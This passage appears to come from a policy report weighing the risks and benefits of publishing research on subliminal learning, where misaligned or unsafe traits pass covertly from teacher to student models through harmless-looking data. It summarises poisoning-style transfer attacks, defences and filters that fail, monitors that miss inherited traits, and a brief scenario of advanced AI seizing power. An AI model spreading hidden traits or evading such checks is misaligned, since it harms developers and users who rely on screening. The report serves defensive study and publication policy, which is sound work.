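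Dubiński and colleagues looked for traits too complicated for a single vector. They fine-tuned a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, an arbitrary skill no model could have learned from the web. Students trained on the teacher's unrelated writing learned part of the skill, and no instruction the researchers tried worked as well. The researchers then trained a steering vector directly on the task, which should show roughly the best that one vector can do at one layer. They repeated the test with counting letters, which the original model could already do, but poorly.

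| Test | Original model or simple baseline | Best steering vector | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the network, familiar inputs (R²) | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Predicting the network, new inputs (R²) | not given | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Counting letters, familiar range | 27.3% | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Counting letters, larger counts | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.1% |

R² is the share of the variation in the outputs that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect. The baseline in the first row is a simple linear formula fitted to the data, because the original model could hardly answer in the right format.

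The vector did about as well as the student on familiar inputs but much worse on new ones. On letter counting, the vector also beat a weaker group of students, which reached 44.1 per cent. Several vectors at different layers might do better, but the researchers did not test this. They conclude that vectors may explain some subliminal learning but that students can also acquire traits no single vector reproduces. A safeguard that monitors only one direction could therefore miss part of what a student inherits.

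### Controlling the drift towards a trait

Liu and colleagues developed the clearest example of a defence based on a mechanism. They began by measuring how much more likely a piece of text becomes when the model has an instruction to show the trait. For a response r, this preference gap is

G(r) = log P(r | trait instruction) − average log P(r | neutral instructions)

Text written by a teacher with the trait has a positive gap on average, because the teacher wrote it under the trait instruction, but individual examples may have a gap in either direction. An example's gap only weakly predicted its effect on a student in one training step, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. After 200 steps, a group's average gap correlated much more strongly with the student's movement towards the trait, at 0.77 to 0.85, although each figure comes from only ten training runs. Many small effects in the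 same direction seem to add up, which would explain why inspecting examples one at a time reveals so little.

The defence therefore watches the student instead of the data. During training, it repeatedly checks the probabilities that the student gives to a fixed set of test answers and uses them to estimate how far the student has moved towards the trait. Training continues as usual while this drift stays within a narrow band. Outside the band, the method adds a penalty:

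total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × (distance outside the band)²

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The results below show the percentage of answers with the trait and the change in accuracy on the students' training task, continuing number sequences.

| Model and trait | Original model | Ordinary training | Training with the control | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
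|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, malicious answers | 0.0 | 29.5 | 6.4 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, owls | 1.1 | 30.7 | 1.7 | −0.08 |
| Qwen, dogs | 10.3 | 28.9 | 13.6 | −0.10 |
| Qwen, whales | 0.6 | 48.1 | 0.3 | −0.12 |
| Llama, owls | 1.0 | 17.8 | 0.6 | −4.34 |

The control worked very well against most animal preferences and less completely against malicious answers, where results also varied a lot between runs. It barely reduced Qwen's accuracy but lowered Llama's by about four points in the animal experiments. Accuracy on number sequences is easy to preserve, so the method might reduce accuracy more when the student is learning something useful.

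A simpler method, a KL penalty, discourages any change in the model's probabilities, whether or not the change is related to the trait. When it reduced malicious answers by the same amount, it lowered accuracy by about twelve points. This comparison is good evidence that understanding transfer can reduce the accuracy lost in protecting a model, at least in this one setting.

The control's main drawback is that the developer must specify the trait in advance. A developer worried about reward hacking could build test answers for it, but the control would not detect an inherited fault that nobody had thought of. Liu and colleagues also leave open whether longer training could let the trait return by a route that the test answers do not measure.

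### Defences for companies that sell fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues studied emergent misalignment from the position of a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. Such a company needs a safeguard that prevents broad misbehaviour without ruining harmless customer projects. The researchers trained Qwen models on subtly bad code or subtly bad legal, medical or security advice, and tried several safeguards during training. Without a safeguard, the smaller model gave misaligned answers to between 4 and 26 per cent of general questions.

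Two safeguards removed nearly all of this broad misalignment. The first adds a vector associated with malicious behaviour to the model's activations during training. Because the vector already pushes the model towards that behaviour, training changes the weights less to produce it, and the company removes the vector afterwards. This cut broad misalignment by 96.6 per cent on average. The second mixes a small amount of harmless material into the customer's data, choosing examples to which a well-behaved model assigns a much higher probability than misaligned models do. It cut broad misalignment by 94.3 per cent.

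The vector method failed badly in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's mathematics score from 66 to 91 per cent. With the vector, the score stayed at 66 per cent at the weaker setting and fell to 38 per cent at the stronger one, so a company that used the method by default would disappoint its customers.

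Mixing in harmless material seems more practical, but models fine-tuned with this safeguard still gave incoherent answers to 11 to 15 per cent of general questions, compared with about 1 per cent before fine-tuning. Most of that incoherence came from the customer's data, since models without the safeguard were usually worse. A bigger concern is that the narrow fault remains, as the model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to about 52 per cent of medical questions with or without the safeguard. Kaczér and colleagues count this as an advantage because the safeguard does not stop a model from learning what the customer asked for, but it also leaves patients exposed to bad advice.

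General-purpose safeguards did worse. A KL penalty reduced misalignment but stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, where it scored at most 1 per cent, against 30 to 38 per cent with ordinary training. The penalty did not hurt performance on a more realistic new task, answering questions in Faroese. A method designed to stop models forgetting old knowledge had almost no effect on misalignment. This is further evidence that developers can't rely on existing tools to protect them from a problem they don't know about. Most of the figures come from single training runs on fairly small models, so small differences between methods mean little.

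### A filter that does not work reliably

Understanding a mechanism does not always produce a defence. If an ordinary filter misses harmful data because they look harmless, a developer might try to find them by their effect on the model. Data attribution does this by estimating how much each training example contributes to a behaviour, based on how training on it would change the model's weights.

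In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three attribution methods on three models, using three animal preferences for each. They ranked the training data by estimated influence, then trained some students on the top tenth and others on the bottom tenth. The ranking worked for dogs in Qwen, where the highest-ranked 30 per cent of examples were enough to produce the full preference, and students trained only on low-ranked examples named dogs less often than the original model did. The difference between students trained on high-ranked and low-ranked examples was much smaller for elephants, and in OLMo ranking whole examples achieved almost nothing for most animals.

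Ranking individual tokens instead of whole examples was more successful. The best attribution method scored between 0.25 and 1.30, where 1 means that the top and bottom tenths of the ranking differ by as much as the full subliminal effect. That range is too wide for a safety filter, and the researchers found no consistent explanation for it. The method also requires sample answers that show the trait, so a developer must already know what to look for.

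Another approach usually did better with tokens. It looks for divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. But it requires several such teachers for comparison, which a developer who receives a dataset from somebody else won't normally have. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* describes an audit with a similar weakness. The audit found traces of the trait in how the data would change the model, but only when a vector had created the trait. The researchers concede that they would probably have missed the traces if they hadn't known the candidate directions beforehand.

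Publishing these failures helps defenders. A developer who reads that an attribution filter works for dogs but fails for elephants won't treat a clean result from such a filter as proof of safety. An attacker learns that the filter is unreliable, which saves them little work if few developers were using it.

### Whether the defences needed the mechanism

Developers can reduce the risk without any special training by choosing a teacher from an unrelated model family, because transfer is strongest between close relatives. Liu and colleagues tested this with malicious number sequences, filling a gap left by Tang and colleagues' experiments on favourite animals. When teacher and student were both Qwen, 45 per cent of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with 8 per cent when both were Gemma. The rate was below 1 per cent in all six pairings of different models. An unrelated teacher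 is still not guaranteed to be safe, as Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which unsafe behaviour passed between model families through filtered records of AI agents' actions.

| Defence | What the developer needs | Does it depend on the mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an unrelated teacher | Knowledge that related models transmit most | No |
| Training on good behaviour afterwards (Askin and colleagues) | Good examples or a well-behaved teacher | No |
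| Mixing in selected harmless examples (Kaczér and colleagues) | Several deliberately misaligned models | No |
| Adding a malicious vector during training (Kaczér and colleagues) | A vector for the trait | Yes |
| Drift control (Liu and colleagues) | A known trait and test answers for it | Yes |

So most of the available protection required only knowing that transfer occurs and roughly under what conditions. One defence also required the means to make misaligned models, which is closer to a recipe than to a diagnostic. Anyone who withheld those means from attackers would need another way to supply them to defenders.

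Defences based on the mechanism of transfer require a developer to name the trait, but accidental transfer is most dangerous when nobody suspects the trait. Developers can choose another teacher or train on good behaviour afterwards without naming it. A plain warning may therefore have given developers more protection against accidental transfer so far than research into mechanisms has. That research is more useful when a developer is worried about a particular trait and has a good reason to keep using a related teacher, because targeted control can then preserve more of what the student was meant to learn.

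### Whether private sharing would have been enough

The large AI companies could have passed the warning to each other privately. Alex Cloud, one of the lead researchers on the original paper, works at Anthropic, so at least one major developer had direct access to the finding. The companies with the most capable models could have started checking their teacher models without alerting potential attackers. Private sharing would probably have warned those companies about as well as publication did.

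A private warning would not have reached everyone at risk, because small companies and university groups also fine-tune open models on text written by related models, and nobody has a complete list of them. These groups are also less likely than large companies to have staff who could discover the problem themselves. They may need the warning more, since the transfer of unsafe behaviour has appeared most reliably with the low-compute adapter methods they tend to use.

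Private sharing would also have left out most of the people who developed the defences. Liu and colleagues work in Shanghai and built on published studies from several other groups, while Kaczér and colleagues work in Germany and used published datasets and earlier defences. Two months after the steering-vector account appeared, researchers including some at Southern Illinois University Edwardsville found cases it doesn't fit. A closed group of companies might have produced equivalent work, since companies have more money and better access to their own models. But the group might also have adopted a monitor based on a single vector, with fewer outsiders to point out what the monitor missed.

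This evidence only partly supports the fourth premise. Publication clearly brought the findings to researchers who then made progress on defences, but none of these studies reports that a company has used its defence in training a product. If companies read the warning and change nothing, publication has helped research on defences more than it has protected anyone.

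## The argument that publication helps attackers

The argument against publishing is that it helps people who want to corrupt other people's models. Some of them can get material into a developer's training data, or release a model that others will use as a teacher. They don't know how to pass unsafe behaviour from one model to another unnoticed, but they can learn this from published research. Developers read the same papers, but on this argument they either gain less than attackers do or take so long to act that the attackers act first.

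All of this has to be roughly true for publication to do more harm than good. The argument could be right even if publication helps developers a great deal, as long as it helps attackers more.

### Motive and access

Hollinsworth's remark that people already upload malicious data for AI models to train on suggests that the motive exists. There is also a case of outsiders changing models through their training text. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the misuse of safety methods, cite studies in which Western models censored themselves when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the Chinese text available for training. The companies had not necessarily intended this.

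Outsiders can influence a developer's training data, but few could do it on this scale. The government shapes much of what people publish in one of the world's main languages, probably to control readers rather than foreign models. The effect also did not involve subliminal learning, since anyone could have seen what was missing by comparing the text with uncensored sources.

Covert transfer is even harder to arrange, because it works best when the teacher model is closely related to the student. The transfer studies by Cloud, Askin, Liu, Dubiński and their colleagues report laboratory experiments and no attacks by outsiders. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because data carrying a trait this way would look clean. There is good reason to believe that people try to poison training data, but much less to believe that they use covert transfer to do it.

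### What attackers cannot work out for themselves

Even a motivated attacker with access gains nothing from a paper that contains only what they already know. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "counterfactual possession" for cases where attackers would get the knowledge without publication, by working it out or hearing of it from each other. Attackers also need some skill to use what they read. Publication therefore helps most those who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone".

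The range of attackers a paper helps depends on what it contains. An insight that only a handful of scientists could have had helps even very capable attackers. A ready-made program helps people with little skill, and trained model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model themselves.

Many attackers could probably use subliminal learning but would not have discovered it themselves. Few people would have guessed that lists of numbers could pass a preference for owls, let alone misalignment, from one model to another, but the experiments used ordinary fine-tuning. A state with its own AI researchers might have found the effect alone. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against reasoning only from the most capable attackers, because publication makes more difference to the many others who have much less talent and computing power.

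Most people with bad intentions have no use for knowing how unsafe behaviour passes covertly between models. Someone who wants a harmful model for their own purposes can download an open one and fine-tune it on openly harmful examples. Covert transfer is useful only to someone who wants to corrupt another person's model, and only if the owner screens the training data well enough to catch cruder attacks. That group is probably small at present, but it could grow as better screening stops the cruder attacks from working.

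### Whether the method is already public

Researchers sometimes reply that their paper does little to help attackers because the method is already public. This reply depends on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a publication adds beyond what public knowledge and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed the idea for open models, whose weights anyone can download, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask how much such a model increases the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. By this measure, a language model that repeats facts about a virus from Wikipedia adds very little risk, even if the facts are alarming.

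Their framework has six steps, and it is fairly easy to adapt them to a paper on transfer.

| Step | What it would ask about a paper on transfer |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would corrupt whose model, by what route and with what resources? |
| Existing risk | What could this attacker do without the paper? |
| Existing defences | What protects the model today? |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What does the paper make possible that existing defences would not stop? |
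| Ease of defence | How will defences change in response, and does the paper help to improve them? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Which of these answers are guesses? |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had suitable tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for faked sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier for non-experts to produce and which nobody had a good way to stop.

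A review of seven earlier studies of misuse found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six had not shown an increase in risk, though this did not make them wrong. A researcher who says that a method is already public is also making a claim about marginal risk and needs the same kind of evidence. Such evidence is often missing even for AI models, which probably get more scrutiny than papers do. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what was already available.

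"Already public" can mean several things. It may mean that attackers could discover the method without help, which Shevlane and Dafoe accept as a reason to worry less. It may also mean that another group is about to publish the same result, or that earlier papers contain most of it. They reject both excuses, and think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Critics of publication are right to reject the excuse that a rival group would publish the result anyway. If each of five groups publishes because it expects the other four to, the result becomes public even if all five would prefer to keep it private. The excuse also weakens the case for publishing. If another group will release the result next month, publishing now warns developers only a month sooner, just as it helps attackers only a month sooner.

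It seems too sweeping to always reject the excuse that earlier papers already gave attackers the same help, because some papers do add almost nothing. Vetter and colleagues' ranking of web documents, for example, produced less misalignment than datasets that were already available. But the excuse fails if a paper improves on earlier ones, even slightly, because attackers gain the improvement and the next paper can build on it.

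### Small additions that add up

A risk assessment can be right about everything in a paper and still underestimate what will follow from it. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that subliminal learning occurred only when teacher and student shared a base model. Anyone assessing the paper's risk then would have counted this as a serious obstacle for attackers. By February 2026, the safety researchers Draganov, Dur and colleagues had published *Phantom Transfer*, which describes an attack that they say does not require a shared base model, and had released the code.

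Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar pattern in the earlier dispute over GPT-2, an early language model. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Some critics objected that GPT-2's text was too hard to direct to be useful for propaganda, but later research soon began to make such text easier to direct. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging a paper by the methods researchers are likely to develop from it.

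Reviewers who judge papers one at a time can let the expected harm from attacks rise by much more than they would approve for any single paper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they approve any paper that raises this harm by no more than 5 per cent of its current level. After ten papers that each reach the limit, the harm is 63 per cent higher, because 1.05 to the power of ten is about 1.63.

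The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses the term "boiling frog" for the way small increases in risk from AI models can add up. It proposes that companies or regulators first decide how much total risk they will tolerate, then compare each small increase with that limit. It also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models become more capable.

The problem arises when the baseline moves. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. If developers use the second, each release makes the next look safer by comparison. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. For transfer research, a fixed baseline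 might be what attackers could do before July 2025, and reviewers would then ask how much all the work since then had added.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, points out that a fixed baseline could also hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Similarly, a research group that used only a fixed baseline might withhold things that everyone else was publishing, with little effect on attackers. But GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that if companies measure risk against one another, one company could trigger many others to lower their safeguards at the same time. In research, one careless release of code could likewise give everyone who works on the same method an excuse to do the same.

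A common baseline would help with both problems, but the whole field would have to agree on it. AI companies have not reached such agreement even for their own models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

The cumulative harm from publishing is not enough to justify withholding research, because benefits also accumulate as researchers build defences on each other's work. Reviewers who add up the harm from ten papers should also add up the protection. Assessing marginal risk is not enough to do this, since Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or count the downsides of not releasing something. The framework also covers only risks that somebody has already thought of, which limits its use in a field that began with an unexpected finding.

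### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) named the general problem an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, while an idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that is already known.

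A released dataset that makes models misaligned is a data hazard, because attackers can use the data directly. Publishing only the finding that traits can pass between models through unrelated numbers creates at most a mild idea hazard, which is the risk that comes from spreading a general idea.

Even when a method is already public, a prominent paper about it can add risk by showing attackers which of thousands of public results deserve their time. This is known as an attention hazard. But a paper in *Nature* with a press release presumably also reaches many developers who would never have seen the preprint.

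### When disclosure favours the defence

Bostrom's categories help describe a danger but do not show whether publication makes it better or worse. That depends partly on how much publication helps defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe list the factors that determine this. Publication helps defenders most if they would not otherwise have learned of the problem, if it prompts more people to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists that is cheap and easy to spread. The first four rows below follow their examples, and the last row applies the same questions to transfer between models.

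| Published knowledge | Is there a good defence? | Can it spread easily? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch that removes the flaw, often within weeks | Yes, through automatic updates |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key | Only giving up a useful system | No, someone has to change the locks in each building |
| How to make a dangerous virus | None for some viruses | Not without a vaccine or treatment |
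| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against nuclear bombs | No |
| How unsafe behaviour passes between models | Partly, through choice of teacher and later training | Easily for closed models, poorly for open ones |

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to change. They cite criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

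That reason applies much less to transfer between models, because the developer controls the technical process where the weakness lies. Choosing another teacher model or adding a stage of training is much easier than teaching everyone to distrust phone calls. In this respect, transfer research is more like research on software flaws than research on fake voices.

The comparison with software has limits, though, because programmers can check that a patch has removed a particular flaw, while developers have no comparable way to confirm that a model has lost an inherited trait. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn that research on defence can help attackers, for instance by giving them a detection system they can use to find out what it misses. Attackers could use Madl's screen for transfer in the same way.

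### How quickly developers can respond

A developer can change its choice of teacher or its later training in the next training run, but none of the defence studies measured how long developers take to adopt such a change. Attackers also need time to prepare material, get it into a dataset and wait for a developer to train on it. Most attackers who learn of a method from a paper will be too late to use it if developers usually react within one training cycle, but they will have enough time if developers ignore the paper.

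Developers may also be able to repair a model after training it, as Askin and colleagues did with their misaligned student models. But a behaviour that an attacker has carefully hidden might survive the repair.

Whether a repair reaches users depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once. But nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, and users can keep sharing copies. If someone finds a flaw in a popular open model after its release, flawed copies could remain in use for years, and other developers could distil from them or build on them.

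The balance can also change as a line of research matures, because a warning loses almost all its value once every defender knows about the weakness. Developers had no reason to suspect subliminal learning before the first paper on it. The tenth paper warns few people who have not already heard, but it may still improve an attack. Later papers need to help defenders in some other way, such as by testing a safeguard or showing that a popular one fails. A paper that only makes transfer stronger or harder to notice offers developers little to make up for the added risk.

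Shevlane and Dafoe write mainly about deliberate misuse, but suggest in an appendix that their questions could also apply to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. Publishing research on transfer between models looks considerably better when the concern is accidents, because a careless developer can pass on a teacher model's faults through ordinary distillation without the help of a paper. The research can therefore prevent accidents while causing hardly any new ones, so the case for publishing it depends heavily on how much harm accidents do.

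### A break-even calculation

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the expected harm over some period (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, all added together) is 4 units from accidents and 1 unit from attacks. If publication leads to defences that cut both kinds of harm by 10 per cent, it prevents 0.5 units of harm. Publication also helps attackers, but it does net harm only if that help adds more than 0.5 units, which is 50 per cent of the original harm from attacks.

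If accidents account for only 0.5 units instead of 4, the same defences prevent just 0.15 units, and the threshold falls to 15 per cent. In general,

break-even increase = cut × (accident harm + attack harm) ÷ attack harm

where the cut is the share of both harms that the defences prevent. The next table gives the break-even increase for several invented cases, with attack harm always at 1.

| Accident harm | Defences cut harm by 10% | By 5% | By 2% |
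|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 7.5% | 3% |
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The middle column could apply if defences that would prevent 10 per cent of the harm arrive halfway through the period, or if only half the expected number of developers adopt them. If no developer changes anything, the threshold is zero, and any help to attackers makes publication harmful.

The calculation assumes that the defences work equally well against accidents and attacks. This favours publication, because attackers can read about a defence and look for a way round it. If the defences cut accidents by 10 per cent but don't reduce attacks, the threshold in the first case drops from 50 to 40 per cent. The change is modest because most of the benefit came from preventing accidents.

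Nobody has measured the expected harm from accidental transfer of unsafe behaviour between models, or from attacks that exploit such transfer. No study shows how many developers change their training after reading a paper, how much harm those changes prevent, or how much easier the paper makes an attack. Laboratory results, such as the share of a student model's answers that are misaligned, measure how strongly a trait passes under chosen conditions. They provide little evidence of how often this happens in real products or how much damage it does.

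The available evidence gives only a rough idea of how much publication can help attackers before it does more harm than good. Accidents are probably more common than covert attacks, which raises this threshold unless successful attacks do much more damage. But there is no sign yet that companies are adopting the published defences, which lowers it. The threshold is very low if companies will ignore the research or would have learned what they needed privately.

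### When the developer or a state is the misuser

The calculation counts developers as defenders. Two papers on alignment methods, the techniques developers use to make a model behave as they intend, examine cases where developers or governments misuse a model.

Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods serve whoever chooses the values. The training that makes a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a historical massacre. Because people disagree about where legitimate limits on speech end, the paper defines misuse narrowly, as use that violates internationally recognised human rights or that serves a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users who cannot see or challenge what has happened.

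Ball and Hackemann give examples of governments and companies shaping a model's answers. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives acceptable answers. Companies also need 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse to answer, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In the United States, Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and its tone soon changed. The change apparently came from the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer puts before a user's conversation. Some of the new instructions also led Grok to praise Hitler.

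In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a related argument about artificial general intelligence, meaning future AI much better than people at every kind of intellectual work. If such a system pursued goals its designers had not intended, it might take power from humanity. If it did what its designers wanted, they might use it to take power themselves, or a government might force them to hand over control. Many current alignment techniques plausibly reduce the danger of misalignment while increasing the danger of misuse, because people can use a system to carry out a complicated plan only if they can control the system.

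They don't think this trade-off is inevitable. In theory, a system that took everyone's interests into account would leave nobody outside the group it served. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile input, might also reduce one danger without increasing the other. But they describe the whole question as necessarily speculative, and the consequences would be less severe for current systems.

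Neither paper is about transfer between models, but a developer who wanted to corrupt its own model would avoid the main obstacles an outsider faces, because it already controls the teacher and the training data. Defensive research could help it too. Liu and colleagues' drift control does not require the unwanted trait to be a bad one, so a government might try to use it to make a model less willing to criticise officials.

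Even so, papers on transfer probably add little to what such a developer can already do. It can rewrite a system prompt in minutes or train the model openly on the answers it wants. A government can also ban models it dislikes, an objection Ball and Hackemann themselves consider. The added risk would be greater where outside auditors judged a model mainly by its training data, because clean-looking data might give them false confidence.

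Neither paper recommends stopping alignment research. Ball and Hackemann cite reported suicides that they link to missing or faulty alignment, and warn that models without safeguards could help criminals and terrorists. They expect the danger to grow as AI systems act with less human supervision. They also discuss the opposing view that adults should be free to get the information they ask for, and that ways around a model's safeguards protect this freedom much as tools for evading internet censorship do. They propose more transparency and independent auditing, competition between models, and making users aware that a model may be censored or manipulated.

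Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment techniques may still be worth using even if they always increase the risk of misuse, depending on how large that increase is compared with the reduction in misalignment. Because nobody knows the size of either effect, they see particular promise in measures that could reduce both risks, such as independent risk assessments before a company deploys a model and less competitive pressure to deploy quickly. They also want technical alignment papers to routinely include a short assessment of whether the technique makes misuse by irresponsible or malicious people more likely.

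## How authors justify publishing

Some papers on how unsafe behaviour passes between models include a short assessment of possible misuse, usually in a paragraph headed "Ethics statement" or "Broader impact" near the references. The researchers name a danger there and explain why they published anyway. Readers can check this explanation against the paper's experiments.

### How much of a teacher's damage passes on

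König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied how a student model's safety depends on how unsafe its teacher is in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They used two small open models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which normally refuse harmful requests. They weakened this refusal in the teacher with steering vectors at five strengths and had it answer harmless prompts. For each strength, they trained a fresh copy of the same model on the teacher's answers. They also trained a control student on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

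The researchers put 100 harmful requests to every teacher and student, and GPT-4.1 judged which responses were unsafe. They used the results to calculate how much of the teacher's added unsafety reached the student:

transfer ratio = (student's unsafe rate − control student's unsafe rate) ÷ (steered teacher's unsafe rate − unsteered teacher's unsafe rate)

A ratio of 0 means that none of the behaviour passed to the student, and a ratio of 1 means that all of it did. The table leaves out the weakest steering because it barely changed the teachers, which makes its ratio meaningless.

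| Steering of the teacher | Llama teacher | Llama student | Ratio | Qwen teacher | Qwen student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Mild | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Moderate | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Strong | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| Strongest | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Qwen students became steadily less safe as their teachers did. Llama students stayed safe until their teacher complied with nearly every harmful request, and then became much less safe. König and colleagues call this a sharp threshold and suggest that Llama's original safety training resists the teacher's influence up to a point. That may be right, but the Llama teacher's compliance jumped from 45 to 94 per cent between two neighbouring strengths, and the researchers measured nothing in between. They also trained only one student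 per strength, so a steep slope would look much the same as a threshold.

Two gaps in the design affect what the ratios mean. The researchers acknowledge that they did not steer any teacher with a random vector, so part of the effect could come from any disturbance to the teacher. They also describe removing repetitive or broken answers, but not answers with unsafe content. The prompts were harmless, but a teacher with weakened refusal might have answered some of them in a visibly more reckless way. Cloud and colleagues' filtered number lists are better evidence that a trait can pass without any sign a reader would notice.

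### Four claims in one paragraph

König and colleagues concede in their broader-impact statement that someone could misuse their method, but reply that activation steering is already well documented. That is true, and they cite two earlier papers on it, but those papers cover only how to weaken the teacher. König and colleagues also measure how much of the damage reaches a student, which earlier papers had not done, so the citations cannot show that publishing this measurement adds no risk.

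They also describe their contribution as measuring transfer, not introducing new attack capabilities. This is a believable account of their aim, but a published measurement can help an attacker even if the researchers never intended it to. This one probably helps very little. An attacker would learn that Qwen students picked up more unsafe behaviour than Llama students, but would still have to persuade a developer to distil from a teacher that complies with most harmful requests. The researchers' conclusion is therefore reasonable, but because the result is hard to use and not because of their intention.

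Their third claim is that measuring transfer is a necessary step towards defences, and that the benefits outweigh the marginal risk. The measurement is necessary only if some defence depends on the ratio. König and colleagues suggest monitoring the teacher's activations while it generates data, or cleaning the data before distillation, but they tested neither. Most of the protection available so far requires knowing only that transfer happens and roughly when. The ratio could even mislead a developer into deciding, from the Llama results, that a teacher with a 45 per cent unsafe rate is good enough. The claim that the benefits outweigh the risk is a judgement, which the researchers introduce with "we believe", and they estimate neither the benefits nor the risk.

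The statement ends by advising anyone who distils from somebody else's model, especially one built on the same architecture, to test the student with harmful requests even if the training data look harmless. The experiments support this advice well. With only 100 requests, the test found 60 unsafe responses from the most affected Qwen student and 6 from its control. The test would not have caught milder damage, since the difference between 5 unsafe responses and 2 could easily be chance. It also works only for faults the tester thinks to look for, but most developers already know to check whether a model refuses harmful requests.

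### Statements in other papers

The table below compares five papers chosen for their differences, so it cannot show how common any kind of statement is. Three of the five have a statement. One of these three is about auditing models rather than transfer, but it contains the most carefully reasoned defence of publishing.

| Paper | Risk admitted | Reason for publishing | Evidence given | Advice to readers |
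|---|---|---|---|---|
| König and colleagues | Someone could use steering to make a teacher unsafe | The technique is already documented, and measurement helps defences | Citations for the technique, no test of a defence | Test students with harmful requests |
| Vetter and colleagues | The methods can induce harmful behaviour | Similar attacks are already public, and understanding helps detection, suppression and data curation | Citations, and experiments that reduce misalignment | Consider curating training data |
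| Kane and colleagues | None beyond ordinary fine-tuning | The method helps auditors before a model's release | A comparison with full fine-tuning, and trial audits | Compare the method with other audits |
| Vir and Bhatnagar | An attacker could spread unwanted traits unnoticed | None | None | Develop better detection and defences |
| Askin and colleagues, earlier version | Misalignment can pass through data that look harmless | No statement, but a hope that the findings will help to block transfer | Experiments that repair misaligned students | Monitor and block unwanted traits |

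Vetter and colleagues, who ranked web documents by how strongly they activate harmful persona features, give the fullest justification for publishing among the transfer and misalignment papers in this report. They argue that fine-tuning attacks are already publicly documented and that they used only models, analysis tools and documents that anyone can get. They also say they do not release the misaligned models and datasets for general use.

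They have better evidence than König and colleagues for claiming that the danger is already public, because the older public datasets produced much more misalignment in their experiments than the datasets they built. Their use of only public materials is a weaker justification for publishing, because it lets anyone with the paper and enough computing power repeat the work.

Vetter and colleagues name three benefits of understanding emergent misalignment: suppressing it, detecting it and curating training data. The evidence is strongest for suppression. When they strengthened a feature connected with safety warnings in a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 20.7 to 2.5 per cent, and a similar change in Gemma 2 cut them from 27.5 to 1.3 per cent. Models trained on bad security advice were harder to repair. The researchers did not test whether the features could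 detect misalignment in a model of unknown history, and the benefit of curating training data is also untested.

### An argument from what attackers can already do

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check whether a model has an unwanted behaviour that ordinary tests miss. An auditor fine-tunes a small share of the trainable weights on obvious examples of the behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn to show it more readily than a model that doesn't.

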